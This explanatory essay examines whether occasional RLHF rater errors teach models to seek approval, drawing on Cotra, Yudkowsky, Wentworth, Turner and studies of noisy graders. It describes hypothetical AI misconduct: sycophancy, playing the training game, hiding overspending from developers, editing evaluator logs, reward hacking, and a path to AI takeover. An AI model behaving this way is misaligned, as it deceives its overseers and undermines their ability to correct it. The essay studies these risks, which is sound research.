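# Whether occasional rater errors during training reinforce approval-seeking

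## What is the argument that rater errors teach a model to seek approval?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its answers. A developer pays people, called *raters*, to score or compare answers sampled from the model, then adjusts the model to give highly scored answers more often. Companies that build chatbots rely on versions of this method, usually together with automated checks, such as running the model's code to see whether it works. Raters make mistakes. They overlook errors in long answers, hold false beliefs, and tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

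Several writers on AI safety expect occasional rater errors to do more than make a model slightly less accurate, even if raters misjudge only two answers in a hundred. They argue that when raters wrongly reward an answer, a model that tries to please them gets a reward that a model trying to tell the truth would miss. Over a long training run these advantages would add up, and the model could learn to seek approval in general, including on questions where no rater ever made a mistake.

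### From a rater's judgment to a changed model

Developers use raters because nobody can write down a complete rule for a good answer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, an article in the online journal *Distill*, starts from the premise that human values are too complex for simple rules, partly because they depend on so many facts about the world. In the article's example, a rule that mentions gender only works in a system that can recognise gender accurately. It is much easier to show people answers and ask which they prefer.

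Suppose a user tells a chatbot that the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon, and asks for a line about it for a school talk. The claim is false. The chatbot could write a cheerful line that repeats it, or it could point out the mistake and offer a true fact about the Wall. A rater who shares the user's belief reads both answers and prefers the cheerful line.

For training purposes that preference has to become a number, the *reward*. The simplest arrangement takes the number straight from the rater: say eight out of ten for the agreeing answer and four for the correction. Human judgments are slow and expensive, though, so developers often train a second network, a *reward model*, to predict them, and then let it score answers in the raters' place. In the usual version the reward model gives each answer a score r, and the developer fits the scores so that the formula

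P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

matches the choices that raters actually made. If raters pick the agreeing line in three comparisons out of four, the fitted scores put it ahead by ln 3, or about 1.1 points. Nothing in the procedure refers to the Moon. The raters' mistake is now part of the reward model, which can repeat it thousands of times with no person looking. The word *grader* covers whatever produces the score, whether a rater, a reward model or an automated check.

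The model in training is a *policy*, which assigns a probability to each possible answer to a question. It might start out correcting the user 70 percent of the time and agreeing 30 percent of the time. The training process samples an answer, obtains its reward, and shifts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that answers with a better reward than usual become more probable. In a 2023 interview with the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours described each weight as moving slightly up or down, in whichever direction would have improved the score, before the process repeats with other tasks. Cotra thought this description was largely accurate.

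One update of this kind barely moves the 30 percent. Many updates together push the policy towards a higher *expected reward*, which is the average it collects over the training questions x and the answers y that it might give:

J(π) = Σ p(x) π(y | x) r(x, y)

Here p(x) is how often question x comes up, and π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to it. Truth affects the expression only through r, to the extent that the grader rewards it. An update after a question about the Great Wall changes weights that also help produce the model's answers about tax law and medicine, which is why people worry that a mistake on one question could affect answers to others.

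### Three motivations with the same record

Different motivations could lead a model to score well in training. It might have the *intended values*, the aims its developers want it to hold, such as giving true answers. It might be *approval-seeking*, choosing answers because raters will judge them favourably, whether or not they are good. Or it might be *reward-seeking*, choosing answers because the grader will score them highly. "Motivation" here is shorthand, with no implication about feelings, for the pattern that best describes which answers a model picks across many situations, including ones that did not appear in training.

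The Great Wall question shows when these differ. In each row of the table below, the model can identify the true answer and predict how its grader will react.

| Situation | Intended values | Approval-seeking | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater knows that the Wall is not visible from the Moon | Corrects the user | Corrects the user | Corrects the user |
| The rater believes that it is visible | Corrects the user, and loses reward | Agrees | Agrees |
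| The rater knows the truth, but a reward model overrates agreement | Corrects the user, and loses reward | Corrects the user, and loses reward | Agrees |

So long as raters are right and the reward model predicts them well, all three models give the same answer and collect the same reward. A million sound judgments would leave them with identical records. Only a mistake separates them, and when it does, the model with the intended values comes off worse. (This holds only where the model knows better than its rater. A truthful model that had picked up the Great Wall myth from its reading would repeat the myth in all innocence.)

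In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra described a similar division with an analogy. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, using only interviews and work trials. The *Saint* does well because they care about the child's interests. The *Sycophant* does well because they want the child to say they did a good job. The *Schemer* has some unrelated goal and behaves well in the trial to get control of the fortune. When the company has a bad quarter, the Saint admits it, the other two may cover it up, and the child may conclude that the other two are better managers.

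The Sycophant corresponds roughly to approval-seeking and reward-seeking together. Cotra uses the name for a motive, whereas most research uses *sycophancy* for a behaviour, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. A Schemer would show that behaviour too. The child's mistake also puts the Saint at a disadvantage while helping the Sycophant and the Schemer equally. A rater error is therefore better evidence that training penalises honesty than that it produces approval-seeking in particular.

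### Cotra's premises

The fullest statement of the argument is Cotra's essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). Cotra, who worked at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, imagines a company called Magma that trains one very capable model, Alex, to do scientific research on a computer. Alex first learns to predict what it will see next, then to imitate what people do. It then goes through reinforcement learning on many kinds of tasks, and much of its reward comes from human judgments of its actions and their results. Cotra assumes that Magma wants the most powerful model it can get, that this method is enough to produce one, and that Magma takes only basic safety precautions. She calls the scenario simplified and very unlikely to happen in exactly this form.

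The part of her essay that concerns rater errors comes down to three premises:

1. Some training situations give a higher reward to an answer that the model knows to be dishonest than to an honest one.
2. The model can recognise these situations and work out what its evaluators will reward.
3. Training favours the strategy with the higher expected reward.

If all three hold, training pushes the model away from plain honesty and towards what Cotra calls "playing the training game". A model that plays it makes its behaviour look as desirable as possible, and knowingly disregards its developers' intentions whenever those conflict with reward.

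Cotra uses examples to support the premise that dishonesty sometimes earns more reward. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have earned more reward by hiding, or at least softening, any discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun. She would be very surprised if Magma's engineers had no comparable blind spots. In milder cases, Alex could seem harder-working or more ethical than it is, much as a barista earns larger tips by acting more charming. It could also improve things that evaluators notice, such as the daily efficiency of a supply chain, while worsening things they rarely check, such as how the chain would cope with a severe shortage. In the interview she added a case from programming. A developer rewards a model for good code and cheap experiments, the model secretly charges its computing time to another team's budget, and the developer, seeing only the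 better code, rewards the overspending.

These are illustrations, not measurements, but the premise only requires that such situations exist, and it would be odd to deny that. More important for the rest of the argument, the evaluator in each case errs because of a belief, a taste, or an inability to see some part of the work, rather than a lapse of attention, and so will make the same mistake again.

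The premise about recognition depends on *situational awareness*, a model's knowledge that it is a model in training and of how it is scored. Cotra expected Alex to have a lot of it. She compared Alex to an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect marks, or a young lawyer who knows that drinking with colleagues after work affects promotion. Alex's training would give it this knowledge in several ways. Human feedback carries information about what people understand and like, developers tell their models that they are AI systems because this makes them more useful, and a model that can do machine-learning research has to understand how training works. In her talk *“Situational Awareness” Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, she suggested that such a model might reason that hired online workers are probably comparing its answers and will choose according to their own idea of how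 an AI model should behave. In a March 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, she guessed that models at the time held such facts only shallowly, the way a weak model memorises that two plus two is four without being able to add.

The Great Wall question requires far less than full situational awareness. The user states the false belief in the message, and a model rewarded for agreeing with users can agree again without any notion of raters, training or companies. Full situational awareness is necessary when the opportunity is harder to spot, as with the hidden computing budget, or when the user and the rater are different people with different opinions. The recognition premise therefore has weaker and stronger versions. The weaker version is easier to satisfy, but a model that satisfies only that version may have learned something much cruder than a strategy for winning approval.

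Most of the dispute concerns the premise about expected reward. If training searched every possible policy for the one with the highest J, the premise would be true almost by definition. But actual training starts from one network and changes it in small steps. In the interview, Cotra granted that the result depends partly on the path training takes, and said that a developer who understood training much better might steer it into a safe region. In the essay, she also considers the suggestion that honesty comes naturally enough to a network to survive even if it earns less reward, but she is not persuaded.

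### Why honesty can at best tie

Cotra argues that even if raters are nearly always right, honesty can at best match the expected reward of playing the training game. For honesty to match it, developers would have to ensure that the training data contain no situation in which the model could realise that dishonesty or manipulation would raise its reward. If a few such situations remain, the model's best strategy is to keep playing the training game and watch for them.

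She gives no formula, but a short calculation has the same shape. Let q be the share of training questions on which a dishonest answer earns more and the model can tell that it does, and let g be the average gain on those questions. Compare a model that is always honest with a model that is dishonest on exactly those questions and honest everywhere else. Their expected rewards differ by

J(game) − J(honest) = q × g

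The gaming model's average advantage is never negative, because the model can still answer honestly whenever honesty scores highest. The advantage is zero only when q or g is zero. In the Great Wall example the gain is four points, so if one question in a hundred is of this kind, the gaming model averages 0.04 points more per question.

The calculation assumes that the gaming model never misreads its situation. If the model loses four points when it wrongly guesses that a rater believes the myth, and gains four when it guesses correctly, it must be right more than half the time to do better than it would by staying honest. The tie claim therefore depends on the recognition premise, and in particular on whether errors follow a pattern that the model can learn.

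If developers did remove every such situation, reward would no longer favor either strategy, and something else about the training process would determine which one the model acquires. Cotra suspects the training game would still be more likely, though she says defending this is beyond the scope of her essay. She also doubts that developers could remove every such situation without particularly clever training schemes, extraordinary caution or both.

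Cotra concedes that if playing the training game only ever meant telling white lies, bending answers to suit an evaluator's politics and putting extra effort into the visible parts of a task, it would not be ideal but need not threaten humanity's existence. Students, employees, advertisers and politicians do such things constantly. Her concern is that a model that has learned to please its evaluators when that is rewarded, and to manage their impressions, might do something far worse after deployment, once it has real power and people can no longer follow its work. Someone can accept that rater errors produce this strategy and still reject the further inference that the strategy leads to catastrophe.

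Cotra also leaves open what the model would want. It might care about the number that a computer finally records, which is reward-seeking, about certain people entering a high number, or about those people believing that it does a good job, which is approval-seeking as defined above. She does not need to choose, because in her scenario each of these goals eventually gives a powerful model a reason to take control. But the difference matters for what rater errors teach, because a rater who believes the Great Wall myth rewards approval-seeking and reward-seeking equally and so provides no evidence about which one a model has acquired.

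### Yudkowsky and Wentworth

Writers on this subject often mention two other claims alongside Cotra's. Both resemble her argument closely enough to cause confusion.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, made his claim as item 20 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect such AI to kill everyone. He writes that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a system that learned to predict their ratings perfectly would have to predict the errors too. The best available predictor of ratings will therefore give the false line about the Great Wall the high score that raters gave it. A better learning algorithm will only reproduce the raters' mistakes more faithfully, which is why Yudkowsky calls this a fact about the environment and not about the optimiser. He adds that a system that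 perfectly learned and perfectly maximised these ratings would kill the people who assign them.

That last sentence is a conditional. In item 20, Yudkowsky argues that things would not be fine even if developers could get a model to want what raters reward. He does not say that training on ratings produces a model that pursues ratings. Four items earlier, he argues nearly the reverse, that training hard on an exact objective does not by itself create a system that keeps pursuing that objective in new circumstances. His evidence is human evolution, which selected for reproductive success and produced people who do not explicitly pursue it. Anyone who cites item 20 as a forecast of approval-seeking therefore needs separate support for that forecast.

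John Wentworth, another AI alignment researcher, does supply it in a written dialogue with Eli Tyre, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023). Tyre is puzzled by item 20. He thinks a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction should lose only a little value in that direction, and he asks why such a model would be catastrophic.

Before Wentworth replies, Tyre describes his own mechanism. When raters judge a model's outputs, they mark down the misrepresentations they catch and reward the ones they miss. Accidental misrepresentation could therefore develop into increasingly sophisticated deception. Tyre wonders whether a developer could avoid this by collecting ratings of fixed descriptions in advance and training a reward model on them, but concludes that the policy would learn to exploit the reward model just as it would have exploited the rater. Wentworth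 agrees that this is a lethal problem but thinks it is a different one from Yudkowsky's.

Wentworth argues that a capable model will probably have a concept of human happiness, or of whatever else the ratings were supposed to track. It will also have a concept of the process that produces the ratings, and its planning could come to aim at either. When Tyre suggests that the model understands both and ends up motivated by the ratings, Wentworth replies, "That's exactly the right idea." He considers the reason obvious. Training rewards high ratings, so whenever ratings and human happiness conflict during training, a model that pursues high ratings will earn more reward than one that pursues happiness.

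As a claim about scores, this is nearly true by definition, since a model that aims at high ratings and predicts them well will tend to get higher ratings than a model that aims at something else. The argument could go wrong only in the step from "would score higher" to "is what training produces", where Wentworth relies on the same premise as Cotra. Tyre questions this step. He suggests that early in training a model has no detailed representation of the rating process and might pick up simpler aversions, such as an aversion to hurting people, that survive into the finished system. By the end, he says he is persuaded only as far as he is willing to be by any argument about what superintelligent systems will be like.

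Wentworth also argues that if raters were omniscient, their ratings and human happiness would coincide throughout training, so reward would not determine which one the model ends up wanting. Other factors would decide, such as which is simpler to represent. When raters are not omniscient, the two do not coincide, and he thinks training favours wanting high ratings. His argument assumes less about the model than Cotra's does. The model needs only an accurate picture of how its ratings come about, and need not deceive anyone deliberately or plan beyond the current episode.

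He also objects to the word "bias" because it suggests that the data are approximately right. He says ratings would do no harm if they were roughly accurate everywhere, but they are very far off in some circumstances, and predictably so. For example, he estimates that queues take up 95 percent of his time at a theme park but perhaps 30 percent of what he remembers afterward, so a rating he gave that evening would reflect his memory of the day rather than the day itself. Such examples make it plausible that people's reports diverge from their interests in regular ways, but they do not show how often raters in a real training run make such mistakes, or how large the mistakes are.

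### Where the conclusion could fail

Suppose the rater in the Great Wall example knew the truth but clicked the wrong button. The false statement would earn the same reward as before, but a model aiming for high ratings could not have predicted the mistake from the question and the answers, so it would have had no reason to agree with the user. An unpredictable mistake like this is a *random error*, whereas a *systematic error* recurs in recognisable circumstances, so a model can learn to predict it. Yudkowsky's claim is explicitly about systematic errors, and Cotra's examples are all systematic errors, so neither supports a conclusion about rater errors in general.

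The frequency of errors matters despite the tie claim. The inequality between the gaming model and the honest one shows which way training pushes, but not how hard. In the example above, the gaming model led by 0.04 points per question. The other 99 questions in every hundred push on the same weights, and on most of them a habit of telling people what they believe earns nothing extra or loses reward. Cotra's view that a few exploitable situations are enough follows if training reliably finds the best available strategy. If training only drifts towards better strategies, amid other influences, a small enough lead might make no difference to the finished model.

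It is also uncertain what a model would generalise from rater errors. A model rewarded for a cheerful, false line about the Great Wall could learn that the Wall really is visible from the Moon, that users preparing school talks want encouragement, that it should go along with whatever a user says about landmarks, or that it should find out what its rater believes and say so. Each of these would have earned the same reward on that question, and only the last is approval-seeking.

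## What does one wrongly rewarded answer change in a model?

A rater's mistake reaches the model only as a number, and its effect depends on the rule that turns rewards into changes of weight. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the rule on which many later methods build. After the model has given answer y to question x, the rule changes its weights θ by

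Δθ = α × (r − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here r is the reward for the answer, and the *baseline* b is an estimate of the usual reward, which might be a running average of past rewards or the average score of several answers the model gave to the same question. So r − b is positive when the answer scored better than usual and negative when it scored worse. The last term, the gradient of the answer's log-probability, is a list with one entry for every weight in the network. Each entry measures how fast the logarithm of the answer's probability would rise if that weight went up slightly. The step size α scales the whole change.

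Williams proved that these changes, averaged over all the answers the model might give, point towards higher expected reward, as long as the baseline does not depend on the answer given. The proof holds for any scores the grader gives, including mistaken ones.

### One update, worked through

Suppose the model has only two possible replies to the user's claim about the Great Wall, agreeing or correcting, and that one number z, called a *logit*, fixes the probability p that it agrees:

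p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This model is fairly honest and agrees 10 percent of the time, which puts z at −2.20. On this occasion it agrees. The mistaken rater gives a reward of 1, the baseline is 0.5 and the step size is 1. The gradient of log p with respect to z is 1 − p, or 0.9, so

Δz = 1 × (1 − 0.5) × 0.9 = 0.45

The logit rises to −1.75, and the probability of agreeing rises to about 14.8 percent. A rater who knew the truth and gave 0 would have lowered the logit by the same 0.45 and the probability to 6.6 percent. So the mistake does two things: it pushes the model the wrong way, and it uses up an occasion on which the model should have been corrected. (A step size of 1 makes the arithmetic visible. Real training runs use much smaller steps.)

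Raters also make the opposite mistake and mark down a true answer because they dislike it. If the model corrects the user and gets a reward of 0, which is 0.5 below the baseline, the logit for agreeing rises by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. That raises the probability of agreeing from 10 percent to only about 10.5 percent. But this model corrects the user nine times as often as it agrees, so over many attempts the two mistakes raise the logit equally, since 0.1 × 0.45 and 0.9 × 0.05 both equal 0.045.

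With more than two possible answers, marking down the truth has a less specific effect. In *Lecture 20* of a University of Toronto course, Grosse and Ba write the update with a separate logit for each answer. The chosen answer's logit moves in proportion to one minus its probability, and every other logit moves the opposite way in proportion to its own probability. Suppose the model corrects the user 60 percent of the time, hedges 30 percent of the time ("people disagree about this") and agrees 10 percent of the time. If a rater marks down the correction, with the same baseline and step size, these become about 52, 37 and 11 percent. Most of the lost probability goes to the hedge because it was already more likely than agreement. The update teaches the model to avoid an unwelcome truth, but it teaches very little about what the rater would have preferred.

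### Why similar questions change too

A network does not keep a separate logit for every question. It computes each one from features of the question, using weights that serve all questions. For a single unit of the kind in the example, Williams's rule becomes

Δw_j = α × (r − b) × (y − p) × x_j

where y is 1 if the model agreed and 0 if it did not, and x_j is the strength of input j. Imagine two inputs, one that is 1 when the question concerns a landmark and one that is 1 when the user has just asserted something. Both are active for the Great Wall question. With a step size of 0.5, each weight rises by 0.225, and the logit rises by 0.45 as before.

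Now another user asserts something false about tax deductions. The landmark input is 0, but the assertion input is 1, so the logit for agreeing is 0.225 higher than before the update. If the model would have agreed 10 percent of the time, it now agrees about 12.2 percent of the time, although no rater has made a mistake about tax. A real language model has billions of weights, and nobody chose its features, so it is hard to predict how much one update will change its answers on other topics.

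Credit also spreads within an answer. A chatbot writes its answer a word or part of a word at a time but gets one score at the end. Williams handled this case by adding up the gradients for all the steps and multiplying the sum by that reward. If the cheerful line gives the Wall's length correctly before repeating the myth, the correct part also gets credit. So does any reasoning the model wrote before answering, if training treats that reasoning as part of the output.

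### Which computation gets the credit?

The model receives the same reward of 1 whatever its reason for agreeing, and nothing in the update records that reason. It might have been honestly repeating a myth from its training data, agreeing with the user out of habit, or seeking approval by predicting what this rater believes.

A toy model gives a way to see how the credit divides. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a July 2026 post from an alignment research group, treats a model as a mixture of "cognitive patterns", each with its own tendency to give certain answers. Training adjusts only how much weight each pattern has. Under that assumption, the update to the logit of pattern c works out as

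Δθ_c = α × (r − b) × [P(c | y) − P(c)]

The bracket compares the probability that pattern c was at work, given the answer, with its prior probability. Rewarding the answer strengthens c when the answer makes it more likely that c was at work.

The table applies this to the Great Wall question. The starting shares are invented and add up to the same 10 percent chance of agreeing as before. The reward, baseline and step size are also unchanged.

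| Pattern | Share before | Share of agreeing answers | Share after one wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the truth and tells it | 90% | 0% | 82.6% |
| Believes the myth | 4% | 40% | 6.9% |
| Habit of agreeing with users | 5% | 50% | 9.0% |
| Predicts what the rater believes | 1% | 10% | 1.5% |

(Agreement rises further than in the earlier example, to 17.4 percent, because four logits move here where only one moved before.)

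The mistake did reinforce approval-seeking, but the plain habit of agreeing gained about eight times as many percentage points. Prediction of the rater now accounts for a slightly smaller share of the agreeing answers than it did before. This result depends on the starting shares. It would reverse in a model that routinely predicted what its audience thinks before writing anything, because most of the reinforcement would go to that prediction. If no part of the model predicted raters, the share for rater prediction would start at zero and stay there.

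So the claim that every such episode favours approval-seeking also assumes that the model was already predicting its rater when it answered, or was close to doing so. "Close" here means roughly that the model represented the rater's likely opinion for some other purpose while it was writing. In Williams's rule for a single unit, the change to a weight is multiplied by its input, so a connection from an inactive feature does not change, while a connection from an active feature can strengthen even if that feature had no influence on the answer. The update could therefore begin to connect the model's representation of the rater's opinion to what it says, but only if that representation was already there.

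Geodesic used its version of the mixture to show that this difference can stay hidden. It gave an aligned and a misaligned pattern identical behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere, then started several runs from different mixtures of the two. The runs looked the same throughout training, but only the run that began with more of the aligned pattern behaved well in the new setting. Geodesic says its toy models do not prove that language models behave this way, and the mixture is certainly too simple, since real networks are not divided into labelled patterns that never change internally. The experiment does show that, under identical rewards, what a model ends up with can depend on where it started.

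### A model has to try the answer first

In the worked example, the model agreed with the user about a myth the rater liked. If the model had corrected the user instead, the rater would have had no agreeing answer to reward. Williams assumes that the learner explores by varying its output at random, so how often a wrong reward occurs depends on how often the model gives the answer that earns it.

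In the two-answer example, the average push on the logit is p × (1 − p) times the difference in reward. This comes to 0.09 when the model agrees 10 percent of the time, and about 0.001 when it agrees once in a thousand times. If the model gives an answer only once in a million times, there is about a 99 percent chance that no rater would ever reward it, even over 10,000 questions with equally mistaken raters.

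The choice of baseline can add to this protection. Suppose the model answers the Great Wall question eight times, correcting the user each time, and a rater who believes the myth scores every answer 0. If the baseline is the average of those eight scores, it is also 0. Then r − b is 0 for every answer, so the rater's mistake doesn't change the model.

Geodesic simulated a related case in which a model could either attempt a task faithfully, which succeeded 80 percent of the time, or use a hack that always earned full reward. When the model started out equally likely to do either, it learned the hack. When the hack started out rare enough, the model learned the faithful solution first, although with long enough training in this toy setting, it eventually learns the hack. The more realistic simulations used small batches of samples, so the outcome depended on luck. Even from a starting point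 that looked safe, some runs happened to try the hack early and then learned it.

Exploration probably gives little protection against ordinary flattery, because people often agree with each other in writing, and a model that learned from their writing will sometimes agree with a user who is wrong. It matters more for elaborate schemes. In the *Appendices* to her 2022 essay, Cotra considers whether Alex, the model in her scenario, might edit the logs that evaluators read or interfere with their scoring software. She is unsure how often Alex would try this, but she argues that if it did, even as an experiment, and nobody caught it, the update would strengthen "whatever moved Alex" to try. That wording rightly leaves the motive open, because the reward would be the same whether Alex was after a high score or had found the exploit by accident while fixing a bug.

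### Turner's thesis

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is the best-known argument against the idea that training a model on reward makes it want reward. It mainly concerns policy-gradient methods like the one above. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. He does not expect training to produce such agents by default. In his account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and these need not have anything to do with reward.

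Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The button reinforces the computations that come before the press, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later learn that the button changes its behaviour, but Turner sees no reason for it to start pressing the button itself, since no thought about the button has ever been reinforced. A robot that cares about tidying up might even avoid pressing it, because it could foresee that doing so would make it care about buttons.

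This conflicts with an assumption that Cotra and Wentworth both need, that if a behavior would score higher, training will produce it. Turner answers that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that reliably accompanies reward. For example, if an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

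Rater errors weaken that answer because they separate reward from truth, but they do not refute it. In the Great Wall mistake, agreeing with the user still earns the reward, so a model that cares about agreement does just as well as one that optimises for reward. The mistake therefore creates pressure away from honesty, but not all the way to pursuing reward itself.

Turner's thesis also applies less to approval-seeking than to reward-seeking. He expects trained agents to pursue something that went along with reward in the past, and a rater's favourable opinion fits that description. It comes before the reward, and it is part of the world the model knows about, like the rubbish. Someone could accept everything in the essay and still expect a chatbot to seek approval.

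### What if the model already represents its grader?

The main reply to Turner's essay can build on an example in the essay, in which a person eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be. Turner says the thought about reward gets part of the credit, and the person becomes more inclined to act on such thoughts. The reply requires only that a model have such thoughts when its training on rewards begins.

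In 2022 Turner doubted that an agent early in training would have thoughts about reward, and asked why anyone should expect it to think about reward any more than about the colour of the wall behind the bin. That is a fair question about a robot that starts from nothing, but language models start from an enormous amount of human writing. In her essay, Cotra argues that predicting many kinds of text accurately pushes a model to learn general principles, including an intuitive psychology of people. Her *Appendices* add that such a model may have been trained on many papers about reinforcement learning, and could therefore adopt the policy of maximising reward "nearly immediately". In a note added to his essay in 2025, Turner conceded that he had not understood this point about pretraining, and that RLHF may well reinforce thoughts about reward. He still thinks the question is empirical.

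Much of the thesis holds despite the concession. In a review posted under the essay, Olli Järviniemi defends its basic point that the definition of reinforcement learning doesn't imply reward-seeking, but he also holds that various forms of reward-seeking are very likely in practice. Both claims can be true. A model can come to pursue reward, but anyone who claims this has to explain how it happens in terms of what the model was computing when it was rewarded.

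Turner and Cotra disagree more about which side has the burden of proof. Turner sees no strong reason to single out reward as the likely goal when so many other things go along with it. Cotra puts the burden on those who expect a powerful model not to play the training game. In her *Appendices*, she argues that they are claiming to know a particular way in which training consistently falls short of the best strategy, and she would want to see researchers predict such shortfalls correctly many times. The update rule does not fully support either view, since it pushes towards reward only from wherever the model already is.

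*Physics of RL* (2026), which presents another toy model, suggests that the reply needs more than the mere presence of reasoning about reward. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve such reasoning and those that do not. The paper acknowledges that a model could in principle score perfectly without ever representing reward, by memorising a good action for every situation, but explicit reasoning about reward has also arisen in actual training. On a single task in the toy model, such reasoning takes over if it starts out more successful than the alternative and the alternative does not improve too fast, or if it improves quickly enough to catch up.

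For rater errors, the alternative to predicting the rater is often a habit of agreeing with the user. When the user and the rater both believe that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, the two strategies earn the same reward, and agreeing out of habit takes less work. Prediction earns more when the user's and rater's beliefs differ. If the user has the facts right and the rater believes the myth, the rater will mark down a model that agrees with the user, but not one that predicts the rater's belief.

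## Do random mistakes and systematic bias have the same effect?

An approval-seeking model can outscore an honest one only where it can predict the raters' mistakes. Suppose every question has one true answer and one false answer, and the model can tell which is which. Raters mean to give 1 to an answer they judge true and 0 to one they judge false, but on a random 20 percent of questions they press the wrong button. An honest model averages 0.80. A model that predicts its raters also averages 0.80, because on every question the true answer is more likely to be rewarded. If it sometimes gave false answers, it would average 0.20 on those questions.

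If raters make no random errors but share a few popular myths, such as the one about the Great Wall, they might reliably favour the false answer on 5 percent of questions. Honest answers would then get an average reward of 0.95, while answers that predict the raters' opinions would get 1.00. These raters make a quarter as many mistakes as the careless ones, but only with these raters does a model get more reward by putting their opinion above the truth.

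Real raters presumably make both random and systematic errors. If the raters who believe the myths also press the wrong button 20 percent of the time, answering honestly earns an average score of 0.77 and predicting what the rater believes earns 0.80, so the advantage of prediction shrinks from 0.05 to 0.03. Developers who train raters to concentrate, without correcting what they believe, therefore make the scores more accurate but also increase the advantage of telling raters what they believe.

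A model earns more reward by following its raters' bias only if the bias misleads them more than half the time. If raters fall for a myth 40 percent of the time, the true answer still scores 0.60 on average, so a model that predicts its raters will still tell the truth. If a rater can't tell the two answers apart and gives both a 1, the tie removes the incentive for honesty without creating one for dishonesty.

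### What random error does to the reward signal

If a grader flips each score with probability p, a right answer earns 1 − p on average and a wrong answer earns p. The gap between them is

(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

With a perfect grader, the gap between the average scores of right and wrong answers is 1. Randomly flipping 20 percent of scores reduces it to 0.6, and flipping 40 percent reduces it to 0.2. At 50 percent the scores carry no information, and beyond that wrong answers score higher on average. If fewer than half the scores are flipped, the average update still favors right answers, but less strongly.

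Individual scores also vary around their averages. If a grader randomly flips a fraction p of scores, the variance of a right answer's score is p(1 − p), which is 0 for a perfect grader and 0.16 for one that flips 20 percent. The number of ratings needed to detect the gap between the average scores of right and wrong answers is proportional to this variance and inversely proportional to the square of the gap. Raising the flip rate from 20 to 40 percent therefore multiplies the number of ratings needed by 13.5.

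Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, derived the same factor for programs that learn to sort examples into two classes. When the two classes have different flip rates, the factor is 1 minus the sum of the two rates. They proved that someone who knows the rates can adjust the training loss so that the noise cancels on average, provided the rates add up to less than 1. The adjustment divides by the factor, so as the factor approaches zero, the guarantee weakens and more data are needed to compensate. On one synthetic dataset, their methods reached over 88 percent accuracy with 40 percent of the labels corrupted. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, later derived similar corrections for rewards, with separate rates for *false positives* (wrong answers that the grader accepts)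 and *false negatives* (right answers that it rejects).

Networks can tolerate far more noise when there are more than two possible labels. In *Deep Learning Is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits from data in which wrong labels greatly outnumbered right ones. If each correct label comes with twenty random ones, each of the ten digits gets about two of the random labels. The correct digit then has about three labels out of 21 and each wrong digit has about two, and that lead can be enough for a network to learn from.

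Human errors in ratings may do more harm than the wrong labels in the digit result, because that result depends on the errors being scattered. If labellers consistently wrote 7 for one particular style of 1, then 7 would be the most common label for that style, and the network would learn to call it a 7. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution in Feature Space* (2022) makes the general point in its title that the effect of wrong labels on a model depends on where they fall among the examples.

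### Experiments with unreliable automated graders

Most experiments on noisy rewards use automated graders, such as tests for a program or an answer key for a sum, because researchers can then plant errors and still know the correct score. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed this kind of training as a competition between right and wrong answers to a single question. They summarise a grader by the number

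J = (share of right answers it accepts) − (share of wrong answers it accepts)

which equals 1 − 2p when the grader flips both kinds of score equally often. If w is the probability that the model answers wrongly, their analysis gives

dw/dt = −η × (J / σ) × w² × (1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J settles the direction. Wrong answers die out when J is above zero and take over when it is below. At exactly zero the model drifts. When the researchers trained a model with three billion parameters on Python programming tasks and corrupted its rewards, accuracy rose or fell on the side of zero that the equation predicts. They conclude that random noise changes how fast a model learns but not where it ends up.

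An overall J can hide a systematic error. The careless raters in the opening example have a J of 0.6 on every question. The raters who believe myths have a higher overall J of 0.9, but that is the average of +1 on 95 percent of questions and −1 on the other 5 percent. The equation applies to each question separately, so it implies that a model will learn the truth on most questions and the myths on the rest.

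Random error can do more than slow training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of flawed automated graders. In one study, flipping the rewards on 40 percent of questions lowered a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test only from 76 to 72 percent. A Llama model collapsed at 30 percent flips, although its grader's J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) was still 0.4. In another study, with a fixed amount of training and a penalty for drifting from the starting model, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. The type of error also mattered. At a J of 0.3, a programming model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with a clean grader. In these cases the models lost competence, but the errors had no pattern for them to exploit.

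*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic errors by training small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and adding one kind of error at a time to an otherwise accurate grader. Randomly flipping a moderate share of the grades delayed learning but had little effect on the final score. Systematic false negatives had a similar effect. When the grader rejected correct answers in a common mathematical format, the model stopped using that format and then learned almost normally. When it rejected correct answers in English, the model switched to Chinese.

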